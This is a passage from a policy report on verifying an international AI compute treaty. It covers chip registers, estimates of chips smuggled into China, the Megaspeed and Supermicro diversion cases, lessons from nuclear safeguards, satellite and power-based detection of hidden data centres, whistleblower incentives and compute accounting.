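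Older chips are harder to identify. Nvidia introduced confidential computing, which relies on a key inside the chip, with the H100 generation. Inspectors cannot confirm the identity of its predecessor, the A100, in this way. They could still test an A100's speed, photograph it, attach a numbered tag and seal its rack. Scher and Thiergart also mention adding a second processor beside an existing chip to report the chip's location. An A100 performs about a third as many 16-bit operations per second as an H100, so about 51 of them equal the treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents. The register would therefore have to record computing capacity as well as the number of chips.

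Aarne and Petrie propose a census of existing chips, based on makers' records and any government registers. They expect high coverage to be fairly easy to achieve, because a small number of multinational companies own most of these chips and keep them in large data centres. They don't expect perfect coverage, since a government could pressure companies into falsifying their records. Some of the older chips might later be sent back to be fitted with security hardware.

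Consumer graphics cards are the hardest to register, because shops sell them to millions of people. Shavit's proposal excluded consumer devices, and Aarne and Petrie think an agreement could probably exempt them. They argue that there are too few of these cards to build a very large cluster, and that a government or major company buying them in bulk would attract attention. An inspectorate could ask distributors to show that a random sample of their cards had gone to ordinary customers.

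Inspectors could leave gaming cards out of the count if the goal were to detect the diversion of 1,000 H100-equivalents, but not if it were to detect the diversion of 16. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card, performs about a fifth as many 16-bit operations per second as an H100. A diverter would need about 4,700 of these cards to match 1,000 H100s, and would lose further performance because the cards lack the fast connections of data-centre chips. Matching 16 H100s would take about 75 cards, few enough to buy from ordinary shops unnoticed.

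## Can an opening inventory be drawn up when chips are already missing?

A register could track every AI chip that leaves a packaging plant after the register opens. But companies and governments already own millions of chips, and inspectors would have to list those before they could calculate a balance. Nuclear inspectors face the same problem whenever a state accepts safeguards. The state sends the IAEA an initial report on all its nuclear material, and inspectors visit to check it. The verified result is the opening inventory, the first PB in the balance equation.

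Suppose a state owns 1,000,000 chips but declares only 950,000. Over the next year it buys 200,000 chips and scraps 50,000, and it records both honestly. Inspectors expect to find 1,100,000 chips at the declared sites, and they do. If PB and PE are the true stocks and H is the number of hidden chips, the account reads

MUF = (PB − H + X − Y) − (PE − H) = (PB + X − Y) − PE

The number of hidden chips, H, cancels out, so the material unaccounted for (MUF) is zero in the first year and stays zero for as long as the state leaves those chips where they are. Inspectors who sample from the declared list can't find them, however often or carefully they count. Only evidence from outside the account, such as a manufacturer's sales records or a chip that turns up in the wrong place, can expose the error.

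### How many chips smugglers took to China

The largest known gap is in China, where US export controls have restricted sales of advanced AI chips since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock and roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China. If 10,000 H100-class chips count as one significant quantity, the smuggled chips amount to 66, with a range of 29 to 160.

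Epoch AI reached this figure by two routes. One starts where chips leave the legal supply chain. The researchers collected the cases of diverted or missing chips in indictments and press investigations, which add up to about 157,000 chips or 282,000 H100-equivalents. They then adjusted this total for allegations that may be false and for smuggling that nobody has noticed:

smuggled chips ≈ alleged chips × share of allegations that hold up ÷ share of smuggling detected

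The detection rate affects the result far more than any other input. If every allegation were true, a rate of 80% would imply a total of about 350,000 H100-equivalents, and a rate of 10% would imply 2.8 million. Epoch AI uses a median of about 25%, partly by analogy with the detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). The main text gives a 90% interval of 10 to 80%, but a note gives 10 to 60%. The researchers think detection is more likely here than in some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender also reveals earlier deals. After allowing for the chance that some allegations are false, they get a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents with this method.

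The other method multiplies the number of sellers inside China by the number of chips each one sells. Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, each normally handling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It then scales the result up, assuming that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers. The median estimate is 700,000 chips, and the interval extends to 2.3 million because the method multiplies two very uncertain numbers.

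The final estimate averages random draws from both models, with more weight on the diversion side. Epoch AI points out that averaging narrows the interval. This narrowing would be fully justified only if the two methods' errors were independent, but five cases appear in both sets of evidence. The true uncertainty may therefore be somewhat wider than the published range, whose upper end is already more than five times its lower end.

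Other estimates are lower but overlap with this one. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, covers only 2024. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, extended the CNAS work to 2025. The table gives medians and 90% intervals from Epoch AI's comparison.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
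|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| CNAS plus ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The estimates agree more closely on the number of chips than on computing power, because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers moved more of the newest chips. This agreement would be stronger evidence if the estimates were independent, but ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI modelled its resale method on the same CNAS study. A mistake in that study could therefore affect all of them.

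Counting only the chips named in documents gives a far lower figure. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records and Asian trade data. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found 50 shipments to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million. At the universities' average price of $30,000 per chip, those shipments would have contained about 440 chips. The two counts add up to roughly a thousandth of Epoch AI's median. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume because it counted only chips explicitly mentioned in the documents. An inspectorate that drew up its opening inventory from public records would leave out nearly all the missing chips.

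### Megaspeed as an item balance

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company founded in 2023, is the clearest example of an item account that doesn't close. According to press reporting that Epoch AI quotes, the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion. Nvidia had catalogued Megaspeed-owned equipment equivalent to about 86,000 processors across the company's sites. With an opening stock of zero and no recorded removals, the balance is

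MUF = (0 + 136,000 − 0) − 86,000 = 50,000

That is 37% of everything the company imported. Epoch AI converts it to about 111,000 H100-equivalents, or 11 significant quantities.

This discrepancy could have arisen without diversion. Some chips may have been in storage or in transit when Nvidia made its catalogue, or Megaspeed may have sold some lawfully, in which case the figure of zero for removals is wrong. Both published figures are totals, so they don't show which chips are missing. In Epoch AI's model, the number of chips that reached China could be anywhere from zero to 50,000.

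The company rejects the allegations. It says it conducts lawful business and complies with US export controls, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that the company has also hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its processors. Such a census could explain much of the gap, but in nuclear terms it would be the operator's own declaration, which an inspector would still have to check.

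Governments have so far acted on the risk of diversion. The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and its agents visited the company with Singaporean police in June 2025. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on its trade blacklist, citing a "significant risk" that they were or might become involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the rule does not state that any diversion took place, and the blog found no reports of criminal charges against the company. Singapore is still investigating whether Megaspeed broke local law. Singapore's prime minister said the authorities had earlier questioned the former chief executive and released her because they had no basis for prosecution.

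Searches have produced partial evidence. Indonesian police, acting on an FBI request, raided a Megaspeed subsidiary and found empty server racks and no processors (Soeriaatmadja, *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary*, 2026). In late November, journalists reported a rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to the former chief executive (Deccan Chronicle, *Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found in China*, 2026). Gigabyte, the Taiwanese company that built the equipment, said on 30 November that it had traced the serial numbers to shipments it made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025 (AsiaOne, *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer*, 2026).

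A rack of this type holds 72 chips, so even if it belonged to the missing 50,000, it would account for only 0.14% of them. It still shows how serial numbers add to a count. The empty racks in Indonesia showed only that the chips were not there, but a serial number in Shanghai was traced to a particular sale within days.

### The Supermicro case

The other large case involves Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), an American server maker. *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026) reports that in March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people linked to the company with conspiring to divert servers containing Nvidia chips to China. The servers in the alleged scheme were worth about $2.5 billion, and Epoch AI estimates that they held about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents.

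More has been proved here than in the Megaspeed case. In October, Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor, pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro and another of the three, denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026).

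The number of chips diverted is less certain than the existence of a conspiracy. Epoch AI found that the indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth of servers in China, although prosecutors wrote that most of the servers ended up there. At the same ratio of chips to dollars, $510 million corresponds to about 29,000 H100-equivalents, or three significant quantities instead of 14.

Supermicro and Megaspeed account for almost 90% of the documented total behind Epoch AI's diversion estimate. If the law firm's census located most of Megaspeed's chips, that total would fall by more than a third. New cases could raise it. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reported charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers, which would hold about 7,300 chips at the usual eight per server.

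### Export controls are not a treaty

These cases are a poor test of how well inspectors could count chips, because nobody had the job of counting them. US export controls regulate the sale, but after that no register recorded who owned each chip, and no inspector routinely checked whether it was still there. CNAS recommended in 2025 that the Commerce Department require notice of every export, re-export and change of ownership, which would have created something close to a register. CNAS also calculated that smugglers had probably made $140 million from three reported deals, while the department's annual budget for enforcing export controls was $55 million.

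With a register of Megaspeed's 136,000 processors and the right to ask for any of them by serial number, inspectors would have needed only seven random checks, by the IAEA's formula, for a 90% chance of selecting at least one of 50,000 missing chips. They would not have known where that chip had gone, but Megaspeed would have had to explain its absence. The US investigation, by contrast, has been open since 2024 and has not produced a public answer on whether chips are missing.

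A treaty would also change who has to declare the chips. Selling restricted chips is not illegal inside China, and a Chinese company that bought some has no reason to report them to Washington. Under a treaty, the Chinese government would have to list every AI chip on its territory, including smuggled ones. A chip missing from Nvidia's or Megaspeed's books could therefore appear in China's declaration, so Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 is not a forecast of how many chips an opening inventory would miss. Negotiators could encourage fuller declarations by promising no penalties for chips declared before a deadline. Some owners would still hesitate because an honest list would expose their suppliers.

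The smuggling figures can also understate how many chips would be missing from a treaty's opening inventory. They leave out chips that a state bought legally or made itself, which it could hold back as a secret reserve.

### South Africa and North Korea

The IAEA has twice had to check an opening declaration from a state that had already made nuclear material in secret. South Africa had built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and it admitted this publicly in 1993. The highly enriched uranium came from a plant that had stopped running in 1990, so inspectors used the plant's operating records to calculate how much it could have produced. They compared the result with the stock South Africa had declared and found the two consistent. The calculation would have been unreliable if South Africa, which had given up the weapons by choice,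 had not let inspectors see the records and the sites.

North Korea declared in 1992 that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors took samples, and the chemistry did not fit. Plutonium contains some plutonium-241, which decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then reveals when somebody last purified the plutonium:

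americium-241 ÷ plutonium-241 = e^(0.0485 × years) − 1

The ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 is about 5% one year after plutonium is separated and 16% after three. The samples gave several ages, so North Korea had separated plutonium more than once. The IAEA asked to visit two sites where it suspected North Korea had stored waste from the separation. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the treaty. The inspectors had shown that the declaration was false, but they couldn't establish how much plutonium it omitted.

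*Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* finds that inspectors may be able to prove a violation beyond doubt but can never definitively establish compliance. This explains why the two outcomes differed. One sample was enough to disprove North Korea's declaration, while South Africa's could not be proven even though a decade of records did not contradict it.

Inspectors can date nuclear material by its radioactive decay. The nearest substitute for chips is the serial number. If a manufacturer numbers its chips in sequence, and a state's declaration contains only 90% of the numbers between 1 and 1,000,000, the state has 100,000 chips to explain. This check works well for chips from a foreign manufacturer that keeps its own list, but it is much weaker for domestically made chips because the government could order the manufacturer to skip or reuse numbers.

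### Rebuilding the stock from records

Inspectors could try to do for chips what they did for South Africa's uranium. Sales records are the best place to start, since a few companies design nearly all AI chips and know how many they have shipped. The calculation would be

unlocated chips = chips shipped − chips counted − chips known to be destroyed

If Epoch AI's 660,000 H100-equivalents are 3% of the world's stock, the total was about 22 million at the end of 2025. An error of 1% would be 220,000, or 22 significant quantities. To limit the error to one significant quantity, inspectors would have to account for 99.95% of the world's chips. They could count most of the chips in large data centres and locate some of the others by signal delay.

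Scrapped chips are harder to account for because nobody has had to record the destruction of AI chips. Inspectors cannot easily tell a chip that failed and went to a recycler from one that somebody has hidden. If owners have had their chips for one year on average and 5% fail annually, about 1.1 million H100-equivalents would have failed. An error of one percentage point in the estimated failure rate would again amount to 22 significant quantities. Data on warranty returns would reduce this error, but only for chips that customers sent back. Inspectors therefore can no longer expect a discrepancy of zero in an item account with incomplete past records, which is also the main weakness of a bulk account.

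Inspectors could use factory records to find chips that were never listed in a sales ledger under their true owner's name. TSMC's records, for example, would have included the dies that reached Huawei through another customer. But inspectors can't retest rejects that a factory crushed two years ago, so they would have to trust the old yield logs. An operator who hid 6,000 dies a month by reporting a false yield, as in the wafer example, would have 144,000 after two years, or about 14 significant quantities.

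Electricity records are even less precise. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 10,000 of them draw about 14 megawatts. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had around 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A 10% error in the power attributed to these chips would correspond to 200,000 H100-equivalents, or 20 significant quantities. Newer chips also do more computation per watt, and a chip in a warehouse uses no power. Power bills are useful mainly for testing whether a particular building could have run the chips its owner claims.

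Inspectors could compare the records and investigate discrepancies, so these errors would not simply add up. An opening inventory for today's chips would still probably be uncertain by tens of significant quantities. That figure is a rough judgement, because no published study has tested such a reconstruction. If inspectors could use the records to halve the width of Epoch AI's interval, about 65 significant quantities of uncertainty would remain.

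That comparison overstates the problem in one respect. Many of the smuggled chips went to separate buyers in batches of a few hundred or a few thousand. A government would have to collect and house them before 66 significant quantities could become 66 secret clusters, and doing so would give inspectors other chances to notice.

Waiting for the old chips to wear out might not solve the problem. If 5% fail each year, almost 600,000 of 660,000 hidden chips would still work after two years. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a significant quantity would by then be about 1,100 chips, and the hidden stock would have grown from 66 significant quantities to about 540. But for a treaty that aims only to preserve a balance between rivals, the hidden chips would matter less each year because declared stocks would grow.

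There is therefore a good case for opening a register before it can be complete. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that all the strongest nuclear verification systems had grown out of weaker ones, and recommended starting with an incomplete system for AI whose gaps governments could close quickly later. Epoch AI estimates that smuggling tripled from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, though it may have slowed since prosecutors broke up several large operations. At the 2025 rate, each month of delay would add four significant quantities to the stock that inspectors would have to reconstruct.

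## Can inspectors find clusters that nobody declared?

To train a model on chips it left out of its opening inventory, a state has to install, power and cool them, and a large cluster needs a building that inspectors might notice. Baker and colleagues treat the search for undeclared clusters as separate from checking how operators use declared data centres. Nuclear inspectors divide their work in a similar way, and they began searching seriously for undeclared activity only after a failure in Iraq.

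IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and the nuclear material accounts balanced. After the Gulf War of 1991, the inspectors learned that Iraq had also been running a large secret weapons programme, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha. *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* concludes that making sure a state has no undeclared facilities is probably more important than making small improvements at declared ones. It adds that the IAEA is not an intelligence organisation, so its success depends heavily on what member states are willing to tell it.

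Even before the Additional Protocol, inspectors could request a special inspection of an undeclared site, but the state had to agree, and if it refused, the agency could only turn to the UN Security Council. A state that accepts the protocol must also describe every building on its nuclear sites and report on related research and on factories that make equipment such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors can enter any building on a nuclear site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already inspecting the site. They can also ask to take environmental samples at other places they choose.

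An AI treaty could copy this approach. States would list every data centre above a certain power capacity, and inspectors could ask to enter any unlisted building that looked like one, without having to prove from the outside that it contained AI chips.

### What satellites show

Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a large AI data centre usually has cooling equipment on its roof or beside the building. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists this equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation as the three features that together distinguish such a site from a warehouse or factory. In images where each pixel covers 30 cm or less, analysts can count the fans on each cooling unit. From that they estimate how much heat the site can remove, and so how much power its computers can use.

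By early December 2026, Epoch AI's database listed 99 AI data centres, which together had 15.7 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment, or 20.4 gigawatts including cooling and other overheads. The largest, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, had 1,246 megawatts and computing power equivalent to about 1.5 million H100 chips. Epoch AI estimates that the database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30 to 79%. Coverage was about 15% in November 2025, when Epoch AI announced the project in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*.

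Working mostly from public evidence, Epoch AI has located perhaps half of the world's AI computing power. This is encouraging, but few of the owners were trying to hide their data centres. Epoch AI usually learns of a data centre from a company announcement, a news story or another database, and then looks for it in satellite images. After the New York Times reported on Amazon data centres in Mississippi, for example, the researchers searched one county for freshly cleared land and compared the buildings they found with a known Amazon site in Indiana. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concludes that such images are better for following construction than for finding a data centre from scratch.

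Construction does give inspectors time. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a site in Inner Mongolia where land clearing began in October 2023 and the first building started operating 20 months later, in June 2025. The researchers inferred which buildings were operating from water vapour, parked cars and coloured streaks in the images that show the fans are turning. They could also tell that one of the site's three zones lacked the cooling capacity for AI work. For the largest sites, Scher and Thiergart now seem somewhat too pessimistic in thinking that satellites were unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others.

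A state could save much of the construction time by using an existing building. The company xAI installed the first 100,000 chips of its original Colossus cluster in a disused Memphis factory in about four months.

Images give only a rough idea of how many chips a building contains. Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. At that margin, a site estimated to hold 100,000 H100-equivalents could hold anywhere from 71,000 to 140,000, a range of about seven significant quantities of 10,000 chips. Misidentifying equipment can cause larger errors. Epoch AI's researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, so their first estimate was 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Satellites therefore can't replace a chip count at declared sites, where an operator could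 add thousands of chips without changing the view from above.

### The size at which the signals fade

The power a cluster needs follows from the number of chips:

site capacity = chips × server power per chip × 1.14 × PUE

The factor of 1.14 is Epoch AI's allowance for computing equipment outside the AI servers. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of the whole site's power to that of its computing equipment, and Epoch AI normally assumes 1.2 to 1.4 at peak. An Nvidia server with eight H100s uses up to 10.2 kilowatts (kW), or 1.275 kW per chip. Multiplying this by 1.14 and by the PUE gives 1.7 to 2.0 kW of site capacity for each H100. Average consumption is typically 60 to 80% of capacity, which is consistent with the earlier figure of 1.4 kW per chip.

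| H100 chips | Site capacity | Average draw | Visible cooling | Similar sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 170–200 MW | 140 MW | Long rows of large units | The largest factories and cryptocurrency mines |
| 10,000 | 17–20 MW | 14 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | Many factories, campuses and ordinary data centres |
| 1,000 | 1.7–2.0 MW | 1.4 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |

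In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examined how each signal weakens as clusters shrink. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Cooling towers are unusual on buildings that small. Only 3% of US commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 43% of larger buildings. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same chillers as a mid-sized office, and a cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning equipment.

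The claim that satellites reliably detect facilities above 10 MW rests on thin evidence. It comes from a single project by the researcher Joshua Clymer, whose image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. According to Epoch AI, Amazon's standard data centres are an exception among larger sites because they have no obvious fans outside, yet can house tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power. Inspectors could also face many false alarms. If a classifier wrongly flagged one industrial building in a thousand, they would have 1,000 false leads in a country with a million such buildings.

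Electricity records become less useful at about the same size. Data centres use nearly constant power day and night, unlike offices, but so do smelters, paper mills and cold stores. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. If one team could check 200 sites a year, checking 1,325 sites in a year would take seven teams, and checking 30,000 would take 150. Millions of commercial customers use about 0.1 MW.

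Inspectors would also need records from utilities, which the state may control. A site with its own generators might not appear in those records, though the generators may be visible. In spring 2025, photographs taken from a plane showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's original Colossus site. According to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI had been offered permits for 15.

The power a cluster needs also depends on its type of chip. Colossus 2 has about 0.84 kW of electrical capacity for its computers per H100-equivalent, while Horinger, which uses Huawei's chips, has about 2.1 kW. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents would therefore need 8.4 MW for its computers with Colossus 2's mix of chips and 21 MW with Horinger's. As chips become more efficient, the same amount of computing will become harder to detect from outside.

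With a training threshold of 10^25 FLOP, inspectors would be looking for clusters of about 10,000 chips, which is close to the limit of what satellites can find. Lowering the threshold to 10^24 FLOP would reduce the cluster size to about 1,000 chips, and the buildings that house clusters this small resemble ordinary commercial buildings.

These estimates assume nobody is trying to hide the site. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out secret clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they consider the upper end difficult to achieve. Heat is harder to disguise than a building's appearance, and in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), Wasil, Reed and colleagues consider infrared imaging particularly promising. Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for buildings that stay at a nearly constant temperature all day, and using geophysical sensors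 to detect underground construction.

### A comparison with enrichment plants

Secret enrichment plants are much harder to detect than large clusters. Making weapons-grade uranium that contains 25 kg of uranium-235 from natural uranium takes roughly 5,000 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort. Modern centrifuges use about 50 kilowatt-hours per unit, so a plant that produced this amount in a year would draw less than 30 kW on average, about as much as 20 H100s. That is too little for inspectors to find the plant from its electricity use.

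Nuclear inspectors have a much better chance of detecting undeclared enrichment once they get inside a site. Enrichment plants release microscopic particles of uranium, and a laboratory can measure the isotopes in a single particle. In 2003, inspectors found traces of highly enriched uranium in swabs from the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran, even though Iran had extensively renovated it before letting them take samples.

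Inspectors can sometimes find traces of enrichment years later, but they need to find an AI cluster while it is still in place. Once the operator has removed the chips, a swab from the empty data hall would reveal nothing about the computing done there. Inspectors could still find an unusually large power connection, and old electricity bills might show when the site had been running, but this would not prove that it had trained a model or even held AI chips.

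### Purchases, informants and inspections

Inspectors can also look for the purchases that a cluster requires. Wasil and colleagues suggest checking customs data for AI chip imports far beyond what a region's declared data centres need, and requiring banks to report unusually large purchases of AI hardware. Inspectors can also check air-quality permits, which data centres in the United States normally need for their backup diesel generators. These records work best for finding clusters built by private companies. A government that makes its own chips doesn't need to import them, and it can exempt its own projects from permits and bank reports.

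People who work on a secret cluster may report it. Three of the six verification layers that Baker and colleagues propose depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Satellite images are only a supplement in their scheme. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, but their effectiveness depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. If n people know, and each independently has a probability p of reporting it, then

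chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each staff member has a 1% chance of reporting a secret project, a project with 100 staff has a 63% chance of being reported, while one with 20 staff has an 18% chance. If screening and fear of punishment lower the chance per person to 0.1%, the chance for the project with 100 staff falls below 10%. These figures assume that people decide independently, but in practice they don't, and a government can select the staff it trusts most.

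Rewards can make people more likely to report an undeclared cluster. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the resulting penalties. In one case described by Wasil and colleagues, three people received $83 million for exposing the misuse of customer funds at Merrill Lynch. A reward is less useful to somebody who can't safely contact the inspectorate or leave the country. Regular interviews would at least give staff a chance to talk.

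A report or a suspicious image would usually lead to a challenge inspection, which is a visit at short notice to a suspected site. New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each side 18 inspections a year. If inspectors made 18 visits at random among 1,325 large data centres, they would have a 1.4% chance of visiting the one with a secret cluster. If intelligence narrowed the list to 30, the chance would be 60%. Intelligence is therefore essential if inspections are scarce, but other states may not trust it, because a state that detects a site may not want to show them how.

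### Many small sites

Everything so far concerns clusters at a single site. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, found that limiting cluster size would not by itself stop a large training run, because a developer could split the run among many small sites. Rahman also rates several countermeasures by how well they would work against private developers and against states.

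| Countermeasure | Against private developers | Against states |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low |
| Memory threshold for clusters | Medium | Medium |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium |

These ratings are one researcher's judgement, but there are good reasons to rank the register highly. Splitting a run across many sites wastes computing power, so the developer needs more chips, and a register makes extra chips harder to obtain. If many chips stopped reporting their locations at once, that would also be a warning. The main gap is older hardware that cannot report its location securely.

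Whistleblowing becomes more effective as the number of sites grows. Small sites are harder to see from above, but Rahman points out that somebody has to buy, install and maintain the equipment at each one, so more people know about the project. By the formula above, doubling the staff from 100 to 200 would raise the chance of a report from 63% to 87%. The US Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward people who report violations of chip export controls. Rahman recommends a similar programme for unauthorised training runs.

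The MIRI draft treaty defines its limit of 16 H100-equivalents by arithmetic speed alone, but training also requires memory to hold the model. Rahman proposes that states also register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. The simulations suggest that an evader would then need about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality, and that a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about 50% more. Evasion would still be possible, but informants and inspectors would have more opportunities to discover it.

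Rahman expects the rule to burden ordinary users little, since a standard server with eight H100s has only 640 gigabytes of memory. But a newer server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips has 1,536 gigabytes and also exceeds the treaty's existing limit on speed. Inspectors would therefore have to track many businesses that own a single modern server, with or without the memory rule.

### How much depends on the chip count

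Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as the cluster-size threshold falls, the search for hidden clusters will fail before other kinds of verification do. Chip tracking is less sensitive to the threshold because inspectors follow every chip from the factory, regardless of the size of the cluster it joins. If the tracking works, no new chips reach secret sites, and inspectors only have to search for clusters built from chips that were already missing when the treaty began.

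The number of missing chips also limits the size of any hidden cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They think much of the remainder is traceable too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. That is about 100 significant quantities, so the limit is very loose on its own.

Satellites and power records can rule out some of the ways a state might use those chips. Suppose it had 660,000 hidden H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's central estimate for the chips smuggled into China. A single data centre holding all of them, at 1.4 kW each, would draw more than 900 MW, making it one of the largest in the world and very hard to miss. If the state split them into 66 clusters of 10,000, inspectors might find some. If it split them into clusters of 1,000, inspectors would probably find none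 without a tip from an informant or an intelligence agency.

Inspectors could therefore be fairly confident that a country had no secret cluster of several hundred thousand chips, even if their chip count had large gaps. To be as confident about clusters of 10,000 chips, they would need a nearly complete count and good intelligence about the chips still missing. For clusters of 1,000 or fewer, they would have to rely almost entirely on the count, because they would rarely see anything from outside a building that made them doubt the country's declaration.

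## Can the computation inside a declared cluster be balanced?

An inspectorate could know where every chip in a country is and still not know what the chips had computed. An operator could run a forbidden training job in a declared data centre, on registered chips that never leave their racks, and the chip count would still match the register. To find such a job, inspectors would have to account for the computation itself. In the AI chain, computation is the closest thing to bulk material, because operations have no serial numbers and inspectors can only measure or calculate the total. Researchers call this compute accounting. Inspectors compare the computation a cluster could have done with the computation its operator declares:

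computation unaccounted for = (chips × peak rate × time) − idle capacity − declared work

Unlike the equation for material unaccounted for (MUF), this one has no opening or closing stock, because computation can't be stored and idle chip time can't be used later. Inspectors therefore need an opening inventory of chips but not of computation. They can resample a plutonium tank if they doubt a reading, but they can't measure what a chip did last March if nobody recorded it at the time.

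### How accurate the balance has to be

A cluster of 100,000 H100s, each with a peak rate of 10^15 FLOP per second, has a capacity of 3.2 × 10^27 FLOP a year. At 40% utilisation it performs about 1.3 × 10^27. The other 1.9 × 10^27 is idle capacity, which includes the time busy chips spend waiting for data, and it is the largest deduction in the account. If the operator reports 40% utilisation but achieves 40.3%, the difference is almost 10^25 FLOP, enough for a training run at the EU's threshold.

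An error of 1% in the work performed is 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than that run, which is 0.79% of the year's work. With the false-alarm and detection rates used earlier for plutonium, the smallest detectable loss is 3.3 sigma, so detecting the run requires a sigma of no more than 0.24%. Of the bulk plants described earlier, only enrichment plants, with an expected error of 0.2%, meet that standard. The requirement gets stricter as clusters grow.

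| H100-equivalents | Work per year at 40% utilisation | Share taken by a run of 10^25 FLOP | Largest acceptable sigma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP | 7.9% | 2.4% |
| 100,000 | 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP | 0.79% | 0.24% |
| 1.5 million (Colossus 2) | 1.9 × 10^28 FLOP | 0.053% | 0.016% |

These figures assume an operator who spreads the run over a year, using about 800 chips. An operator in a hurry might use 10,000 chips for 29 days. The run would account for a tenth of the cluster's work during that time, and inspectors who closed the balance monthly could detect it if sigma were 3%. As with plutonium, abrupt diversion is much easier to detect than slow diversion.

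### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues describe three layers that rely on technology and three that rely on people. The layers that rely on people also help in the search for undeclared clusters.

| Layer | What it would record | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Signed records of the code and data each chip ran | Researchers have often broken such features, and some chips might need replacing |
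| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | Huge data volumes, and no complete method for checking a job from them |
| Power and other analog sensors | Power draw, temperature, electromagnetic signals | Very different amounts of work can use the same energy |
| Whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence (three layers) | What staff know or let slip | A state can choose a small, loyal team |

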